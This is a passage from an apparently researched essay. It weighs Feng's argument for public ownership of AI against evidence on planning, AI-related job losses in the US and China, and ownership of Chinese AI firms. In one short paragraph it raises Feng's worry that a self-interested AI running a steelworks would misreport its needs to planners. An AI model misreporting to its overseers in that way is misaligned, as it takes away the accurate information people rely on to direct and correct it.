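They also call machine learning brittle, because a system trained on one set of aerial photographs makes far more mistakes when the pictures change. That was a fair description of many systems in early 2022, but it has little bearing on current AI, which handles unfamiliar problems much better.

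The argument about exploration doesn't depend on AI being weak, but it also doesn't prove that companies must be private. Bennett and Welsh themselves write that the best strategy for a very intelligent AI would be to copy itself and let each copy specialise. A state could own all the copies and let them compete. But the state would also have to close the ones that failed, including those backed by powerful officials, and it would face little pressure to do so without rival owners or free criticism.

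### The best case for planning

The most promising answer to Xu comes from his own essay, where he writes that a factory's internal incentive problem disappears when it needs few workers or none, because machines have no incentive problem. Feng expects machines to do nearly all the work. The knowledge of how to make things would then be in the machines, and a planner could copy it. There would be no workers to shirk and far fewer managers to exaggerate how much steel they need. The automation that causes the unemployment Feng predicts would also remove some of the main obstacles to planning.

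Xu does not draw this conclusion, because a company has the simple goal of profit, while a national economy is supposed to serve everyone's welfare, which no planner knows how to measure. The objection is reasonable, but markets don't measure everyone's welfare either. They give more weight to people with more money, and in Feng's scenario most people have very little. A planner could give everyone the same income and let them choose what to buy.

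Feng's own warning that machines might learn self-interest is a bigger obstacle, because this case for planning assumes that machines report honestly. A self-interested "rational robot" in charge of a steelworks would have the same reason to exaggerate its needs as a Soviet manager had.

Computer simulations cannot yet settle the dispute. Fernández Salguero tested a planner against two kinds of market in invented economies with 150 sectors and 140 firms. Each system received a loss score that combined 11 faults, including unmet needs, inequality, pollution and corruption. Although the planner had imperfect information about demand, it did better in all 15 of the main test economies. In the first ten, its loss averaged about 0.10, compared with 0.31 for the ordinary market and 0.27 for an improved one.

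But Fernández Salguero warns that the design favoured the planner. The program gave the planner the full table of what each sector needs from the others, information that Hayek said no planner could have. In a typical simulated economy, about 41% of sectors had no firm at all, so the market could hardly supply those sectors' goods. The program also assumed that the planner never violated people's rights. Innovation entered the program only as a penalty, and neither the planner nor the firms could invent anything.

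### Does AI favour central decisions?

The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) suggested that AI may have changed the terms of Hayek's argument. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig turn this idea into a model of who should own what. In their model, a headquarters and several local managers run a business, such as a chain of cafes, and people put in more effort when they own the cafes. If managers cannot pass on their knowledge of their neighbourhoods, the business does best when they own their cafes, as Hayek would expect.

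If AI can record that knowledge and pass it on, the answer depends on two quantities. The coordination gain, λ, is the factor by which running the cafes together multiplies the return on extra effort. Local autonomy, α, is the share of her usual return that a manager could earn without headquarters, from 0 to 1. Suppose there are N similar cafes and headquarters can process information about K of them. Central ownership is then certain to produce more if:

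λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)]

With ten cafes and an α of 0.2, central ownership is sure to win only when λ is above 6.2 if headquarters can keep track of only two cafes. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all ten, a λ of 1.25 is enough.

Walmart is their main example. From 1987 it linked its shops to headquarters by satellite, and managers there began deciding what each shop would stock. Some Marxist economists therefore see Walmart and Amazon as planned economies, as the Cosmos Institute notes. But Walmart buys from suppliers who can refuse its price and sells to customers who can go elsewhere, so it gets many of the figures it plans with from the market. In *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, a working paper from a Beijing university, Zou (2025) accepts that AI improves planning within companies and governments but argues that such planning works best inside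 a competitive market.

The model may not even hold for companies. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, points out that headquarters also has knowledge that is hard to write down, such as how to handle marketing and supply chains. If AI can pass this on to the owner of a single cafe, she may no longer need the chain. He cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well as teams without it. He also doubts that a model of one organisation supports conclusions about command economies. This model does not, since big companies could beat small ones and still operate in a market.

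Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence fits the first of Feng's two futures better than the second. The four largest American retailers had less than 15% of the market in the 1970s and now have more than 40%. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that companies with this much economic power can turn it into political power by lobbying and controlling what people read. A state that owned the data and ran the plan would have both kinds of power from the start.

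## Jobs, wealth and ownership of AI from the essay to 2026

In 2018 Feng called mass unemployment inevitable but gave no date, and it had not arrived by the end of 2026. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026 (HRD America, December 2026), about the same as when the essay appeared. But employers were hiring very little. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that payrolls fell by 6,000 that month, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000.

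### Jobs in the United States

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026. That averages about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off more than a million people in an ordinary month. The monthly numbers have not risen steadily. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 38,579 announced cuts blamed on AI in May 2026 and 1,265 in October.

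Lichtenberg points out that the count misses companies that stop hiring or let a team shrink as people leave. It may also include jobs that AI cannot do. Andy Challenger of the outplacement firm said in April that the money for these roles was going to AI whether or not AI was replacing the workers, so some companies may be cutting staff to pay for AI. Goldman's model estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June.

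Goldman also estimates that construction jobs tied to data centres have grown by 319,000 since 2022, relative to the trend in construction. These jobs end when the buildings are finished, so they are a poor guide to the long run that Feng was writing about.

Payroll records give a better picture of hiring. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how far large language models could take over their tasks, then divided them into fifths. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth grew by about 4%, so there was no general loss of jobs.

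Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. The study's headline figure of 19% is the gap between the two groups. If each had started with 100 young workers, the exposed occupations would now have 89, which is 19% fewer than the 110 in the rest. Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs.

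The gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people, and base pay has not changed similarly. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all this. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller difference. But the gap widened from 15% to 19% in about a year, long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms. AI probably explains part of the gap, though nobody can yet say how much.

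Other studies do not contradict this. The Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found no sign that exposure to AI was related to changes in employment, but it looked at the whole workforce. Lichtenberg's *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (2026) reports Goldman's finding that workers aged 35 and over suffer most when they lose a job to AI, but they can still be less likely than younger workers to lose one.

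A hiring freeze can also hide a large change for years. An occupation that stops taking beginners shrinks only as its older members leave, and the people who would have joined it may find worse jobs elsewhere without appearing in the unemployment figures.

### Why low unemployment does not refute Feng

Companies have historically saved automation for recessions. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes research by the Goldman economist Joseph Briggs on the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators. The share held steady during expansions and dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, without recovering afterwards. Low unemployment in a growing economy is therefore weak evidence about how AI will affect jobs in the next recession.

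Briggs expects AI to displace up to 9% of workers during the transition, and slower hiring to reduce employment by another 3%. These losses would be painful but far smaller than Feng predicts, since he expects most people to be unable to find work. Many of the displaced workers would also find other jobs. Briggs assumes that AI will eventually raise productivity by 15%, a modest gain for a technology that could do nearly everything people do.

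Feng's claim is about AI of that more capable kind, and its arrival may be hard to foresee from employment figures. Suppose a job consists of ten tasks of equal length and AI can do nine of them. One worker can now produce what ten produced before, and if the lower price makes customers buy ten times as much, nobody loses a job. Once AI can do the tenth task, the employer needs no workers, however much customers buy. In most industries demand would not grow tenfold, so some jobs would disappear earlier, but the largest loss could still come when AI learns the last task.

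Forecasters disagree widely about when AI will reach that point. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the forecasting group AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In a debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. Full automation takes longer than the technical breakthrough because companies have to adopt the systems and someone has to build the robots.

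However, if present figures can't refute Feng's prediction, they can't support it either. He would be wrong if AI could do nearly all work cheaply and most people still had jobs that paid a living wage. On the AI Futures Project's timetable, it could become possible to test this within a few years.

### Jobs in China

Chinese employers also seem to be cutting hiring before they cut staff. Zhang Dandan, an economist at Peking University, said in Caixin's *AI Is Freezing Entry-Level Hiring More Than Cutting Jobs* (2026) that overall employment and unemployment were stable because companies preferred to freeze recruitment. Yicai Global's *China's Labor Market in AI Era* describes a database that ShanghaiTech University built from 743 million job advertisements posted between 2022 and April 2026. The university's researchers found pressure on jobs that ask for one to three years' experience but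 expected no systemic unemployment crisis.

The jobs under pressure are similar too. Goldman sees AI reducing employment in customer service, marketing and graphic design. The recruitment platform Zhaopin has recorded fewer openings in customer service and editing, according to Caixin's *AI Drives a Two-Way Shift in China’s Labor Market, Survey Shows* (2026).

These figures are less informative than the American payroll records, because a company can advertise a job and never fill it, or fill one without advertising. Hiring in China is also weak for another reason. In *消费偏弱是周期性还是结构性现象？*, the economist Hu Weijun (胡伟俊, 2026) writes that the collapse of the housing market since 2021 has badly hurt consumption and employment. Housing makes up about 60% of Chinese families' wealth. So when universities report a poor year for graduate recruitment, AI may be only a small part of the cause.

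### Profits and wages

Feng also predicted that the owners of AI would grow rich from rents while workers lost their wages. Companies worldwide are spending more than $1 trillion on AI in 2026, according to Goldman, and few can afford to compete on that scale. This points to concentrated ownership, but the owners of the data centres will lose money if demand for AI disappoints.

Much of the money goes to hardware makers. Caixin's *China's AI Boom Masks a Deepening Economic Divide* (2026) reports that surging demand for computing power brought triple-digit profit growth to China's electronics and semiconductor industries. This fits the idea that scarce equipment produces more of the rents than the patents and copyrights Feng emphasised do.

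Labour's share of income has fallen, but AI cannot be the main reason, because most of the decline happened after 2000 and before ChatGPT's release. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put workers' share of output in nonfarm businesses at 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. The figure doesn't show whether AI oligarchs, landlords or oil companies gained what workers lost.

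### Who owns Chinese AI

China did not nationalise its AI industry. Private shareholders own most of Alibaba and Tencent, the two companies Feng praised, and both develop AI models. Liang Wenfeng set up DeepSeek in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, the hedge fund he founded. This continues an old pattern, as *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) recounts how engineers founded China's first private computer company in 1984, overtook the state's own efforts to make software for typing Chinese characters, and won government ministries as their first clients.

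The state directs these companies in other ways. In 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market power. The same year a state-backed investor bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and received one of the subsidiary's three board seats. A stake of that size gives officials a say in the company's decisions but brings the public almost no income.

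China did not adopt the data nationalisation that Feng raised in Shanghai. A central policy document of December 2022 divided rights over data into the rights to hold them, process them and sell products made from them, and companies can have all three.

The government's jobs policy also relies on instructions to private employers and local officials. On 23 October 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, told local governments to be careful about how widely and quickly AI spreads through industries that employ many people, and to minimize disruption to workers. Farquharson (2026), in *China's AI Jobs Problem*, says such a clear request to slow down is new, although the state still strongly promotes the spread of AI.

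China has closely supervised private companies but has not brought them under public ownership, so whether it has followed Feng's remedy depends on which of the two he meant. Young people in both China and the United States face a similar freeze in hiring, so the supervision has not clearly produced a different result for workers.

### Cai Fang's alternative

Cai Fang, one of China's leading labour economists, has proposed a remedy for AI job disruption that does not change ownership. He is a former vice president of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution. He published the proposal on 19 June 2026 on the front page of Study Times, the newspaper of the Communist Party's central training school. Guo and Jia (2026) translated it in *Cai Fang's prescription for AI job disruption in China*.

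Cai shares much of Feng's fear. He expects AI to move from average office work to expert work, and then, through robots, to manual work. He writes that the mismatch between people's skills and the available jobs may be irreversible. But his answer is training and welfare:

- Employers would pay a living wage, which covers a decent standard of life, where the law now requires only a minimum wage.
- Every older person would receive a basic pension, without conditions and without having paid contributions.
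- The state would expand its allowance for the poorest, drawing on the idea of a universal basic income.

The pension suits Feng's scenario best because people could receive it even if they had never found steady work. A living wage helps only those who have a job, and it gives employers another reason to buy machines. Training helps people move to work that AI cannot do, but Cai himself expects such work to become scarcer.

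To raise the money, Chinese economists have discussed a "robot tax" on monopoly profits from AI, but many worry that it would discourage companies from modernising, according to Farquharson. Proposals rely more on value-added tax, which buyers pay as part of the price of goods. One economist warns that reform could take ten to twenty years. Hu is more optimistic about the budget. He notes that China's economy grew by 5.4% in the first half of 2026 before adjusting for inflation, while the government could borrow for ten years at about 1.7%, which makes its debt easier to manage.

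Delay could do harm because job losses may lead to more job losses. Companies dismiss workers, households spend less, and companies facing weak sales use AI to cut costs again. Farquharson reports that many Chinese economists fear this cycle. Growth in retail sales had already slowed from about 8% in 2019 to about 1% in the first half of 2026. Hu blames the slowdown mainly on housing, but it still leaves the economy less able to absorb another shock.

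According to Axios' *The global stakes of China's slowdown* (2026), China needs more investment in production to compete with the United States in AI, but more household spending to revive its economy. In July the government published its first five-year plan devoted to consumption, which promises higher incomes and stronger safety nets (Tan, *China bets on local consumers to power its AI ambitions*, 2026). The plan is closer to Cai's programme than to Feng's.

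### Proposals for public ownership elsewhere

Outside China, some writers, such as Ackerman, want the state to take over AI companies completely, while others would give the public a share of them.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested one method in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Large companies would pay a yearly tax in shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and a public fund would distribute shares and money to all adult citizens. If a company issued new shares to pay the tax and nobody sold any, the public would own about 22% of it after ten years and half after 28. The tax would transfer ownership much more slowly than nationalisation, and citizens who needed money might sell their shares back to the rich. But the government would not have to buy or run the companies.

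The United States has also acquired shares through subsidies. In August 2025 the government agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in exchange for grants, most of which it had already promised. Taxpayers gain if Intel's shares rise, but the stake comes with no board seat and gives them little control. By contrast, the Chinese state's 1% stake in ByteDance's subsidiary gives it influence but very little money.

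Yanis Varoufakis, a Greek economist and former finance minister, argues for a more general change. In *The Left must embrace freedom* (2026), he writes that only the Marxist left wants to rethink property rights over machines, algorithms and natural resources. The British writer Paul Mason also expects AI to give its owners enormous wealth and power. But in *Artificial intelligence and the end of capitalism*, he prefers to use automation to expand free time and activity outside the market, which he distinguishes from the communist project of eradicating the market.

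### Lu Zhoulai and Yanis Varoufakis in 2026

Arguments much like Feng's remain common among Marxists. In a speech published in June 2026, *AI技术加速，可能成为资本主义完美的爆破点*, the Chinese professor Lu Zhoulai (卢周来) called AI a possible "perfect detonation point" for capitalism.

Lu draws on the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who saw capitalism renewing itself as new technologies destroyed old industries. Railways and electricity took decades to build, which gave societies time to adjust their institutions and spread the benefits. Lu argues that a few American companies gained control of AI's models, data and computing power within years, leaving societies no time to adjust. Meanwhile, labour's share of income keeps shrinking. He suspects that AI may be capitalism's last technological revolution.

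His account of jobs goes well beyond the evidence. Lu says that each new AI job in the United States eliminates dozens of traditional ones, but total employment grew in the payroll records that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied. The comparison with railways is more convincing. Even so, a short time to adjust makes a crisis more likely but does not show that governments will fail to respond.

Lu rejects the basic income that some technology leaders favour, because those leaders would keep the productive assets while everyone else received subsidies. He calls this a false socialism of distribution without production. As the earlier example of a 100-unit economy showed, a tax can pay workers as much as public ownership can, so Lu's objection is about power. Altman's plan is an exception to Lu's claim that such remedies never change ownership, since it would transfer shares to citizens every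 year.

Varoufakis reported in September 2026 that AI had revived Marxist economics in China. His article is available in English from Pearls and Irritations as *China's AI boom is reviving Marxist economics*. The economists he describes start from Marx's theory that only human labour creates economic value. On their account, machines pass on the value of the labour that built them but add no new value, so profits shrink as machines replace workers. Investors then buy property and other assets that yield rent, and industry declines.

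These economists think China can escape because its companies use AI to make goods and release the AI cheaply as open-source software. As the labour needed to make goods falls towards zero, they become so abundant that their prices collapse. The Chinese state can accept falling profits and distribute the gains, whereas capitalism needs crises or wars to restore profits.

Feng wanted public ownership to stop AI's owners from charging rents. On this path to abundance, competition from cheap open-source software could remove many of those rents instead. But goods would still not be free, because factories need chips, energy and land, whose owners can charge for them. Falling prices also help little if wages fall faster, and other Chinese economists fear this cycle of weak demand.

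By November Varoufakis was predicting that AI would lower both total wages and capitalist firms' profit rate, while a few technology giants grew more dominant. *Umělá inteligence a iluze produktivity* (Varufakis, 2026), the Czech version of that article, calls the result the decline of capitalism. If competition forced ordinary companies to pass their savings on to customers while paying the giants for AI, those companies could lose even as AI's owners gained.

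In the September article he also asks whether the Chinese state would use the new wealth for human flourishing or produce "a parasitic elite". The economists he describes expect the state to wither away once it has delivered abundance, as Marxist theory promises, but citizens would have little power to make it do so. China's constitution rules out any challenge to the Communist Party's monopoly on power, and the authorities have consistently stopped people from organising independently, as Bequelin points out.
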